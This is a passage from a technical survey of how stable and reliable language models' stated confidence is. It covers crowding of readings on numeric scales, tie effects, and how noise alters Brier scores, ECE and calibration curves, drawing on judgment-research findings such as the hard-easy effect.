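Crowding also occurs in larger models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its readings. The middle 90% of each model's readings fell within a range 7% to 12% as wide as the full scale.

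They then changed the scale in three ways, always explaining that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. Some scales had fewer steps, such as 0–5 and 0–20, some started higher, such as 60–100, and some had unusual limits, such as 0–73 and 3–38.

The preference for round numbers persisted. On the 3–38 scale, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of readings, although they are only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers. Up to 21% of readings were well outside the permitted range. Raising the lower limit to 60 pushed readings even closer to the top and made them worse at separating right from wrong answers.

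Using fewer steps helped a little, up to a point. Dai and Wang measured discrimination with meta-d′, a statistic from signal detection theory that is zero when confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers. They also give the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by a measure of task performance. The averages below include a seventh model, Llama 3 8B:

| Scale | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
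| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

All seven models did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The advantage also held for two models at higher temperatures and for GPT-5.2 under two other prompts.

The size of the effect warrants some caution because the calculation divides readings into high and low at 0.90 or 0.95 after rescaling, and that cutoff means something different on each scale. Above 0.90, the 0–5 scale has one possible value, the 0–20 scale has two and the 0–100 scale has ten. AUROC on the undivided readings would be a fairer comparison.

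It's also unclear whether the 0–20 scale makes readings more reliable. It spreads them out more, but the extra spread could come from larger differences between items, more noise, or both. The better discrimination suggests that at least some of the extra spread reflects real differences. Repeated readings on both scales would settle the question.

### How ties affect the statistics

Crowded readings produce many ties, which can make a rank correlation very sensitive to small changes. Suppose 90 of 100 items have a confidence of 0.95 and the other ten have different, lower values. The tied items share the average of ranks 11 to 100, which is 55.5. If one of them drops to 0.90 on the next reading, still above the other ten, its rank falls to 11. This change of 0.05 moves it 44.5 places, while one of the ten low items could rise from 0.20 to 0.88 and move at most nine.

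The intraclass correlation has the opposite weakness, because a few extreme items can dominate it. If 98 items each have an expected reading of 0.95, two each have one of 0.20, and the within-item standard deviation is 0.02, the correlation is about 0.96. Without the two low items, it is zero. An evaluator can check for this by recalculating the correlation without the lowest few items.

Simple agreement is misleading too. If a model's stated confidence is random, 95% nine times out of ten and 90% otherwise, two readings of an item will still match 82% of the time.

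The treatment of ties can decide the conclusion. For 33 models, Cacioli tried splitting each model's readings at its median. When readings equal to the median counted as high, 31 models were classed as valid, but when they counted as low, 28 were classed as invalid. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes a related problem with ranking images by confidence. The model used only four confidence values, and more than 91% of its readings were tied. If software leaves ties in file order and the easier images come first, confidence will seem to rank the images well. The experimenters therefore broke ties at random and averaged the results over 200 orders.

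AUROC counts a tied pair as half correct, which avoids this problem, but ties still limit how high it can be. If 92% of readings are tied at the top and 35% of answers are wrong, AUROC can't exceed about 0.61, even if every lower reading belongs to a wrong answer.

An evaluation of crowded readings therefore needs both a reliability coefficient and the within-item standard deviation, because the coefficient alone would make crowded A look much noisier than it is. The coefficient is still necessary because a model that always says 95% has a within-item standard deviation of zero and would look perfect on that measure alone.

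### When uniformly high confidence is justified

Someone could object that an accurate model's readings should crowd near the top. If a model is right 95% of the time on every kind of question, and its errors can't be predicted, then 0.95 is the best confidence for every answer. The items then have no real differences to measure, so low reliability is not a fault.

This is correct, so a low reliability coefficient does not prove that a model is bad. But the argument applies only when confidence matches accuracy, and in most of these experiments it did not. The small models in the validity screen were wrong on 24% to 41% of the questions. In Dai and Wang's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it rated 95.

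The objection also requires that nothing distinguishes the errors in advance. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57% correctly, but 97.7% of its readings were at the ceiling, and their AUROC was 0.554. A measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions, and a classifier trained on its activations reached 0.805. The model's probabilities and activations therefore contained information about which answers were wrong that was mostly missing from its stated confidence.

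In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli fine-tuned the model on confidence targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. Almost all readings were then either 5% or 95%, and AUROC rose to 0.774, though accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Readings split this way could change more between runs than crowded readings and still be more reliable. If 5% of items switched between the two values from one run to the next, the average change would be 0.045, twice that of crowded A, but reliability would be about 0.90.

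The objection is harder to test on very accurate models because they make so few errors. Cacioli gave 20 frontier models 452 two-choice questions and asked them whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 24 errors and kept 23 of them, which looks like blanket confidence. But the screen needs at least 35 errors to establish this, even if the model keeps all of them. A model with 95% accuracy would have to answer about 700 questions to make that many errors.

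Adding harder questions would produce more errors and widen the range of readings, but it can also inflate a correlation. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between verbalized confidence and the output of a classifier on the models' activations. When they calibrated the readings separately for each model and question set, the correlation over all the data rose to 0.83, mostly because some sets were harder than others. An evaluator who combines easy and hard sets should therefore also calculate reliability within each set.

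## What unstable readings do to the Brier score

Noise in confidence readings raises the Brier score by an amount that depends on the within-item variance, not on reliability. Crowded A and the running example have fairly similar reliabilities (0.50 and 0.64), but noise adds only 0.0004 to crowded A's Brier score and 0.0225 to the running example's.

### The expected score when the answer is fixed

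Take an item whose answer and mark $y_i$ stay the same. Each reading is $c_i = m_i + e_i$, where $m_i$ is the expected reading and $e_i$ is an error with mean zero and variance $v_i$. The squared difference between the reading and the mark is

$$(c_i-y_i)^2 = (m_i-y_i)^2 + 2(m_i-y_i)\,e_i + e_i^2$$

Over many readings, the last term averages $v_i$. The middle term, called the cross-term, averages zero, because $m_i - y_i$ is a constant for the item and the errors cancel out. Averaging over all items gives

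$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier score of one reading}] = \text{Brier score of the expected readings} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

The Suez Canal answer illustrates this if its three readings (0.90, 0.70 and 0.80) stand for all possible readings. Their squared differences from the outcome average 0.047, which is the sum of the squared difference for the expected reading of 0.80 (0.040) and the variance of the readings (0.007).

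The proof doesn't require errors to be normal or symmetric, so it still holds when readings are limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose an item gets a reading of 1.00 on nine runs out of ten and 0.50 on the other. Its expected reading is 0.95 and its variance is 0.0225. If the answer is right, the average squared difference between reading and outcome is 0.0250, which is 0.0025 + 0.0225. If the answer is wrong, the average is 0.9250, which is 0.9025 + 0.0225.

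Unequal noise doesn't matter either, because the formula uses only the average variance. The limits do affect the expected reading. Errors around 1.00 can only go downward, so the expected reading falls below 1.00, and the formula includes this shift in the expected reading.

Hoessly's simulations agree with the formula. When Hoessly added a random error of up to ±0.2 to perfect predictions, the median Brier score rose from 0.167 to 0.179. This error has a variance of 0.0133, so the formula predicts 0.180.

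For the running example, assume the expected readings are perfectly calibrated. An item with expected reading $m$ is then right with probability $m$, and its expected squared difference is $m(1-m)$. The average over the items is 0.50 − (0.50² + 0.0400) = 0.210. A single reading adds the item-by-prompt variance and the run variance, so its expected Brier score is 0.210 + 0.0100 + 0.0125 = 0.2325. The mean of five readings under five different prompts has a fifth of this added variance, so its expected score is 0.2145.

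Forecasts of news events are a good real-world test because the outcome is the same in every run. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 965 events five times each at temperature 1.0. The Brier score was 0.1861 for single forecasts and 0.1788 for the medians of five. If a median removes about as much noise as a mean, the difference of 0.0073 is four fifths of the within-item variance. That variance is then about 0.009, or roughly 5% of the single-forecast Brier score, and the standard deviation is about 0.10. After training with the Brier score as the reward, the two scores were 0.1648 and 0.1610, which implies a variance of about 0.005.

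### When the answer changes between runs

In many evaluations the model answers anew on every run, so correctness varies as well as confidence. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive a formula for groups of forecasts that also covers this case. With all runs of one question as the group,

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-y)^2] = (m-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,y)$$

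where $m$ is the model's mean confidence on the question and $\mu$ is its expected accuracy. The covariance is positive if confidence tends to be higher on the runs with a correct answer. With a fixed answer, the last two terms are zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose a model answers the Suez Canal question correctly on 80% of runs. Here are three ways it could assign confidence, all with a mean of 0.80:

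| Confidence | Variance of confidence | Covariance with correctness | Expected squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 when right, 0.40 when wrong | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 on a random 80% of runs, otherwise 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last two models have the same spread of confidence, but that spread improves the score of one and worsens the score of the other. In general, variation in confidence lowers the Brier score when the covariance between confidence and correctness is more than half the variance of confidence. An evaluator who mistook the variation in the second row for noise and subtracted its variance would get a score of 0.00, which is far too good.

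This covariance can come only from differences between responses. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats stated confidence as a random draw made after the model writes its reasoning and answer. By then the answer is already right or wrong, so any remaining randomness in the number is independent of correctness and can only raise the expected Brier score.

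How much useful variation do real models have? Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, sampled 30 responses to each question from nine models on four sets of reasoning problems. They then compared pairs of responses to the same question in which one was right and the other wrong:

| Method | Pairs in which the right response had higher confidence | Brier score after rescaling |
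|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.187 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Token confidence over the whole response | 59.0% | 0.192 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.182 |

Most of these percentages are not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the variation within a question is useful, but probably much of it is not. The method with the best Brier score was not the best at telling right responses from wrong ones within a question, because a method can also improve its score by recognizing easy questions.

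### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts in 1973. If the readings take $K$ different values, and $n_k$ of the $N$ items have confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_k$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\mathrm{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

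where $\bar y$ is the overall accuracy. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simpler way to understand the parts. Suppose an evaluator recalibrates the readings by replacing each one with the accuracy of all items that have that reading. The calibration term is the resulting improvement in the Brier score. Uncertainty is the score for giving every item the overall accuracy, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated readings do than that.

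For the running example, the parts are:

| Confidence used | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reading | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 | 0.2100 |
| One reading | 0.0081 | 0.0256 | 0.2500 | 0.2325 |
| Mean of five prompts | 0.0005 | 0.0360 | 0.2500 | 0.2145 |
| One reading, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.2500 | 0.2244 |

Noise adds 0.0225 to the score of one reading, 0.0081 as miscalibration and 0.0144 as lost resolution. The miscalibration occurs because very high readings tend to have positive errors and very low readings negative ones. If the readings are roughly normal, an item's expected reading is on average only 0.64 times as far from the mean of 0.50 as its actual reading. The model is therefore right on about 76% of items with a reading of 0.90 (0.50 + 0.64 × 0.40), even though the expected readings are perfectly calibrated.

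Reliability $\rho$ also determines how the increase in the Brier score divides. When the expected readings are calibrated, a share $\rho$ of the noise variance becomes lost resolution and the remaining $1-\rho$ becomes miscalibration, here 64% and 36%. Noisier readings have a lower $\rho$, so a larger share of the increase looks like poor calibration.

Recalibration can repair only the miscalibration. As the weather researchers Zhu and Ebert explain, a statistical correction cannot improve resolution. In the running example, recalibration lowers the score from 0.2325 to 0.2244, still well above the 0.2100 of the expected readings. Bröcker proves that, under any proper scoring rule, a randomly disturbed version of a forecast cannot have more resolution than the original. For the Brier score, the lost resolution is the average squared difference between the probability of being right given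 the original forecast and the probability given the disturbed one.

The split between calibration and resolution changes if the expected readings are miscalibrated. Suppose they are slightly underconfident, so that accuracy rises by 0.125 for every 0.10 of confidence. The calibration term is then 0.0025 for both expected and single readings, because noise turns the underconfidence into an equal amount of overconfidence. The full 0.0225 that noise adds to the Brier score appears as lost resolution, so the calibration term alone would not reveal the noise.

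### Verbalized confidence and sampling agreement on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues used Murphy's split to compare three kinds of confidence on 842 questions for which they had all three:

| Kind of confidence | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized (five labels) | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
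| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence has the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Its calibration term is 0.006 lower than that of sampling agreement, but its resolution is 0.032 lower, half as high. Ranking the methods by ECE reverses their order by Brier score.

The table uses recalibrated verbal scores, so the low ECE does not show that the models stated well-calibrated confidence. Recalibrating each model and question set separately raised the correlation with the classifier and may also have raised the resolution. The models' own labels could therefore be less informative than the recalibrated scores in the table.

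It is unclear how much of the missing resolution comes from noise, because each question has only one reading per format. The labels could be unstable, or they could be stable but contain little information about correctness. Sampling agreement is also noisy. If a model would give the same answer 70% of the time, the share of ten samples with that answer has a variance of 0.021, nearly as much as the noise in the running example. Sampling agreement still has the best Brier score here because it contains more information about which answers are right.

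### Errors in the binned parts

Murphy's formula is exact when each bin contains a single confidence value. Evaluators usually put a range of values in each bin, and then the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson and colleagues show that the difference depends on the variance of the forecasts within the bins and their covariance with the outcomes. In their forecasts of sea surface temperature, the sum of the three parts exceeded the true score by as much as 25% when there were few bins.

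The gap is smaller with ten bins but can still matter. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to state confidence, the combined parts for verbalized confidence differ from the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006. The top of that range is about three quarters of the 0.0081 miscalibration that noise causes in the running example.

Small samples cause another error. According to Ferro and Fricker (2012), the usual estimates of the calibration term are too large on average and those of uncertainty are too small, while estimates of resolution can be wrong in either direction. The accuracy in each bin varies by chance, and because the gap between confidence and accuracy is squared, this variation increases the calibration term on average. The excess is roughly the number of bins times the average of $p(1-p)$, divided by the number of items, where $p$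 is the true accuracy in a bin. For single readings in the running example, with ten bins and 200 items, the excess is about 0.011, more than the 0.0081 caused by noise in the readings.

For the 842 questions in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the same calculation gives 0.001 to 0.002, depending on how many bins contain readings. The calibration term of 0.0017 for verbalized confidence could therefore be due entirely to chance. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* adds that the usual estimates overstate how much recalibration could improve the score.

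Corrections exist, but Ferro and Fricker show that no version of the split can be completely unbiased. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, found that the corrected estimates also vary more from sample to sample. The Brier score itself needs no bins and has none of these problems.

### What a Brier score can identify

If a developer will use one reading per answer, the Brier score of single readings is the right one to report, because the noise is part of what users will get. In the running example, that score is 0.2325. If the developer will average the readings from five prompts, the right score is 0.2145.

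Scoring one reading or an average of several can change which model looks better. Suppose another model gives perfectly repeatable readings and has a Brier score of 0.220. It beats the running example when both use one reading, but loses when both average readings from five prompts. Turtel and colleagues similarly argue that low noise matters most when people act on individual forecasts, while a noisier forecaster with little bias may be attractive when people can average several forecasts.

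But a Brier score alone can't show whether noise caused a poor result. In another of Hoessly's simulations, adding 0.1 to every prediction gave a score of 0.176, as did randomly adding or subtracting 0.1, compared with 0.166 for perfect predictions. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy would reveal the constant shift, but not whether the random errors would change on another run or stay the same for each item.

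Splitting the score further doesn't solve this. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe a split by the psychologist Frank Yates that includes a term called "excess forecast variance". This is the variance beyond the minimum needed for the observed covariance with the outcomes, and they interpret it as noise. But in the running example it is 0.0336 for the expected readings, which contain no measurement error, and 0.0561 for single readings. Measurement error accounts for the difference of exactly 0.0225, but an evaluator with one reading per item would know only the 0.0561.

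*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model that also defines noise as variation unrelated to the outcome. In one of its examples, a forecaster gives the probability that two coin tosses will both be heads. The forecaster knows the results of one of these tosses and of an unrelated toss, mistakes the unrelated toss for the second one, and so forecasts 1 if both known results are heads and 0 otherwise. The expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for someone who knows only the relevant toss and forecasts 0.5 if it is heads and 0 if it is tails. The extra 0.125 is noise by the paper's definition, but the forecaster would give the same forecast if asked again with the same information.

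Satopää and colleagues also show that forecasts corrected for noise can be indistinguishable from noise-free forecasts made with less information. Recalibrated single readings from the model in the running example have a Brier score of 0.2244, a calibration term of zero and a resolution of 0.0256. A perfectly repeatable, calibrated model whose confidence has a variance of 0.0256 across items would have the same three values. Averaging several readings per item would improve only the first model's score.

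Two independent readings of each fixed answer are enough to tell these cases apart, provided the readings differ in both prompt and run. Half the average squared difference between the two readings estimates the within-item variance. In the running example, the average squared difference is 0.045, so the estimate is 0.0225. Subtracting this from the Brier score of 0.2325 gives 0.210, the score of the expected readings.

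## What unstable readings do to calibration curves and ECE

The miscalibration that noise adds to the Brier score also appears as a flatter calibration curve, the plot of accuracy against confidence. This flattening can raise or lower the ECE.

### Regression to the mean

A reading of 0.90 could come from an item with an expected reading of 0.90 and no error, or from an item with an expected reading of 0.75 and an error of +0.15. An error that large is less likely than none, but far more items have expected readings near 0.75 than near 0.90. In the running example, an item that reads 0.90 is about twice as likely to have an expected reading of 0.75 as one of 0.90. High readings therefore tend to be above the item's expected reading and low readings below it, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

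If the readings are roughly normal, the average expected reading $m$ of the items with reading $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid c] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}\,(c-\mu) = \mu + \rho\,(c-\mu)$$

The errors are unrelated to the expected readings, so the covariance is just the variance between items. Dividing it by the total variance gives the reliability, $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.64$ and $\mu = 0.50$:

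| Reading | Average expected reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | +0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | +0.14 |

If the expected readings are calibrated, the middle column also gives the accuracy. More generally, if accuracy rises by $s$ for each unit of expected reading, it rises by only $\rho s$ for each unit of a single reading. This holds only if the answers are fixed, so that an error in the reading carries no information about whether the answer is right.

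### Two calculations of ECE

Suppose first that the expected readings are perfectly calibrated. The gap at reading $c$ is then $0.36\,|c - 0.50|$. Single readings have a standard deviation of 0.25, and a normal variable is on average $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations from its mean, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = (1-0.64)\times 0.25\times\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.072$$

All of this comes from noise. Ten equal bins would give the same value in a very large sample, because 0.50 is a boundary between two bins.

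Now suppose the expected readings are underconfident, with accuracy rising by 1/0.64, or about 1.56, for each unit of confidence. An item with an expected reading of 0.70 is then right 81% of the time. Noise multiplies this slope by 0.64, bringing it to exactly 1, so single readings have an ECE of zero even though the expected readings have an ECE of 0.090. This linear relationship cannot hold exactly, because it gives about 11% of items an accuracy below 0 or above 1. Capping those accuracies at 0 and 1 raises the ECE of single readings to about 0.014.

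Other slopes give other combinations:

| Slope for expected readings | Slope for single readings | ECE of expected readings | ECE of single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (overconfident) | 0.41 | 0.057 | 0.118 |
| 1.00 (calibrated) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 1.25 (underconfident) | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1.56 (underconfident) | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 |

With a slope of 1.25, expected and single readings have the same ECE, but the expected readings are underconfident and the single readings are overconfident.

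An ECE of 0.072 therefore does not show whether the expected readings are biased, because a perfectly repeatable model whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a slope of 0.64 would have the same curve and ECE. A model can also have an ECE near zero without being reliable. The eight-item model in the opening section is an extreme case, because its readings jump between 0.25 and 0.75 and this noise makes its underconfident expected readings look calibrated.

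Nearly constant confidence can get a good ECE in practice too. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, with a confidence signal from inside the model. On clear images the two calibration plots look the same, but the AUROC is 0.92 for the internal signal and 0.49 for stated confidence, which is no better than guessing. The stated readings all fall in one bin, close to the model's high accuracy.

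### Error models in judgment research

Psychologists faced the same problem. Studies of how people revise their opinions had found underconfidence, while calibration studies had found overconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994), Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalyzed three studies and found both patterns in the same data. People looked underconfident when their judgments were averaged at each level of objective probability, but overconfident when the share of correct answers was calculated at each level of judgment. Erev and his colleagues reproduced both patterns with a model in which random error disturbs a true judgment.

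In an invented example, half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 10% chance. The model always judges correctly which chance applies, but a random fifth of the time it states the other number.

- **Grouped by true probability:** answers with a 90% chance get an average confidence of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74, which looks underconfident.
- **Grouped by stated confidence:** of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.90, four fifths have a 90% chance and one fifth a 10% chance, so 74% are right, which looks overconfident.

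In such a model, the true judgment differs from the expected reading. An answer with a true judgment of 0.90 has an expected reading of 0.74 here, because the errors can only lower it. Asking many more times would give an average close to 0.74, not 0.90. By this reference's definitions, the expected readings in the example are underconfident, but noise makes single readings overconfident.

Random error can produce apparent overconfidence, but it doesn't always. To separate the two explanations, Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method that compares the observed overconfidence with the amount that perfectly calibrated judgments would show if random error were added. In their own study, people were clearly more overconfident than error alone predicted. Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) later argued that the opposing biases come from two distinct sources of error, so Erev also no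 longer attributed them to a single kind of noise.

Evaluators can make a similar comparison for language models if they have repeated readings. In the running example, noise alone would produce a slope of 0.64. If the observed slope were 0.50, the slope for the expected readings would be 0.50/0.64, or about 0.78. That is still below 1, which indicates overconfidence that noise doesn't explain.

The corrected slope depends on which readings the evaluator repeated. Suppose the expected readings across prompts are calibrated, but the evaluator has repeated runs of only one prompt. The observed slope is 0.64 and the reliability across runs is 0.80, so the corrected slope is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. This is correct for that prompt, whose averages are overconfident. It doesn't show that the model is overconfident across equivalent prompts, because the remaining flattening comes from the item-by-prompt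 interaction.

Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, raised a different objection, that people who explain overconfidence as random error appear to use the word for something other than what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The word has at least two meanings. *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence* (McKenzie, 1997) explains that when people pick one of two answers and rate their confidence in it from 50% to 100%, overconfidence means that their confidence is higher than their accuracy. When they rate a given answer from 0% to 100%, it means that their ratings above 50% are too high and their ratings below 50% are too low. The running example is overconfident only in the second sense, since its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.50.

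### Gaps between mean confidence and accuracy

Errors around the expected readings average out to zero, so in a large evaluation with fixed answers they change neither mean confidence nor accuracy. A large gap between the two therefore needs another explanation.

There is also a limit on how much noise can add to ECE. At any reading $c$, the gap is at most the gap in the expected readings behind it plus the average error among those items. Averaged over all readings,

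$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{single readings}} \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{expected readings}} + \mathbb{E}\,|e|$$

This result doesn't require the readings to be normally distributed, and it holds for ECE computed without bins on an unlimited sample. For normal errors, the last term is about 0.80 times the within-item standard deviation, or 0.12 in the running example. For GPT-3.5 in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, it is about 0.024. The gap between the model's mean confidence and its accuracy was 0.59, so run-to-run noise can explain at most a tiny part of its ECE.

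McKenzie's article describes one cause of overconfidence that involves no noise. A person asked whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur may consider only how plausible "liqueur" sounds. If each answer would seem 80% plausible on its own, confidence in "liqueur" should be 50%, but this person reports 80%. McKenzie simulated this with 9,801 combinations of plausibility for the two answers. When the simulated person took both answers fully into account, mean confidence and accuracy were both 0.69. When the person ignored the alternative, mean confidence was 0.75 and accuracy was 0.63.

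The choice of questions can also create a gap between confidence and accuracy. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed studies in which people answered two-option general knowledge questions. In 35 samples of randomly drawn questions, mean confidence was 0.73 and accuracy was 0.72. In 95 samples that experimenters had selected in other ways, mean confidence was also 0.73, but accuracy was 0.64. Difficulty didn't explain all of this difference, because among samples with an accuracy of about 0.65, overconfidence was 0.10 for selected questions and 0.05 for randomly drawn ones. A benchmark made of questions that earlier models got wrong could make a language model look overconfident for the same reason.

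The rule about mean confidence does not hold when the reading determines which answer is scored. Suppose the running example's readings are probabilities of "yes" on yes/no questions, and the evaluator scores whichever answer has the higher probability. A reading of 0.30 then becomes a confidence of 0.70 in "no". Mean confidence is now 0.70 and accuracy is 0.63. Noise causes the entire gap of 0.07, because errors in the readings affect which answer is scored and then inflate the confidence in it. A fixed-answer design prevents this.

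### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have often explained it as a cognitive bias. Juslin and colleagues argue that much of it comes from three problems in the way researchers analyze the data.

- **Scale-end effects.** An error in a judgment near the top of the scale can go only downward, and an error near the bottom only upward. This makes people look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.
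- **Linear dependency.** Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any error in the measured accuracy changes both sides of the comparison. If four groups all have a true accuracy and confidence of 0.75, but their measured accuracies are 0.80, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70, overconfidence has a correlation of −1 with accuracy although no group is biased.
- **Regression effects.** Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so groups with unusually low accuracy tend to have less extreme confidence. This can come from measurement error, or from a lasting difference that would appear again in new data.

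They corrected 17 of their own data sets for the first two problems. To remove the linear dependency, they measured accuracy on one half of each data set and overconfidence on the other half. The slopes below give the change in overconfidence for each unit of accuracy:

| Correction | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | ±0.31 |
| Scale-end effects | −0.41 | ±0.31 |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 | ±0.27 |
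| Both | −0.20 | ±0.27 |

Juslin and colleagues describe the hard-easy effect as almost eliminated, but the interval after both corrections runs from −0.47 to 0.07, so the data are also compatible with a moderate effect. The correction for scale-end effects used an estimated error variance of 0.02, which is close to the running example's 0.0225 but on a scale only half as wide.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in 11 language models. Across six question sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, and mostly underconfident on science questions and SAT reading passages.

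The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the type of question. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability for each guess. With the narrowest range, mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With the widest, mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 percentage points between the two, but confidence rose by only 46.

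They also calculated how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, which they define as one minus the score of the best possible guess. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls in step with accuracy, and a coefficient near 1 means that it hardly responds to difficulty:

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
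| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

Michael and colleagues say the effect occurs because confidence is "a noisy signal of accuracy" and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. These are separate explanations, and LifeEval supports only the second. Each mean covers many questions, so independent errors around the expected readings should largely cancel, and repeating the test would probably give a mean close to 34.2% again for the hardest questions. Noise in the confidence readings doesn't bias the coefficients either, because difficulty is calculated from the life tables and not from the readings. The tables also remove most of the linear dependency, since the accuracy of each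 guess is a known probability rather than the share of right answers in a small sample.

Scale-end effects are harder to exclude because they change the expected reading. Suppose a model always judges the probability correctly but sometimes states a random number between 0 and 1 instead. It would have to do this on about 61% of the hardest questions to turn 9.6% into 34.2%. For the easiest questions, 27% would be enough. Errors this frequent are implausible for the five reasoning models, whose confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability. Since a correlation cannot exceed the square root of reliability, their readings must have had an average reliability of at least 0.88 on this test. For the other six models the correlation was 0.48, which is possible with any reliability above about 0.23. Their readings could be very noisy, or they could be repeatable but poorly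 related to difficulty.

Noise could explain more of the results on the other question sets. It would flatten any curve that groups answers by stated confidence. On the multiple-choice sets, the models gave a probability for every option and the experimenters scored the most probable option, so noise could also have raised mean confidence. That increase is probably small, because with readings this high, errors would rarely change which option ranked first. The LSAT set had only 86 questions after cleaning, so the standard error of a single model's accuracy is about 5 percentage points. If those questions happened to be hard, a model would look more overconfident.

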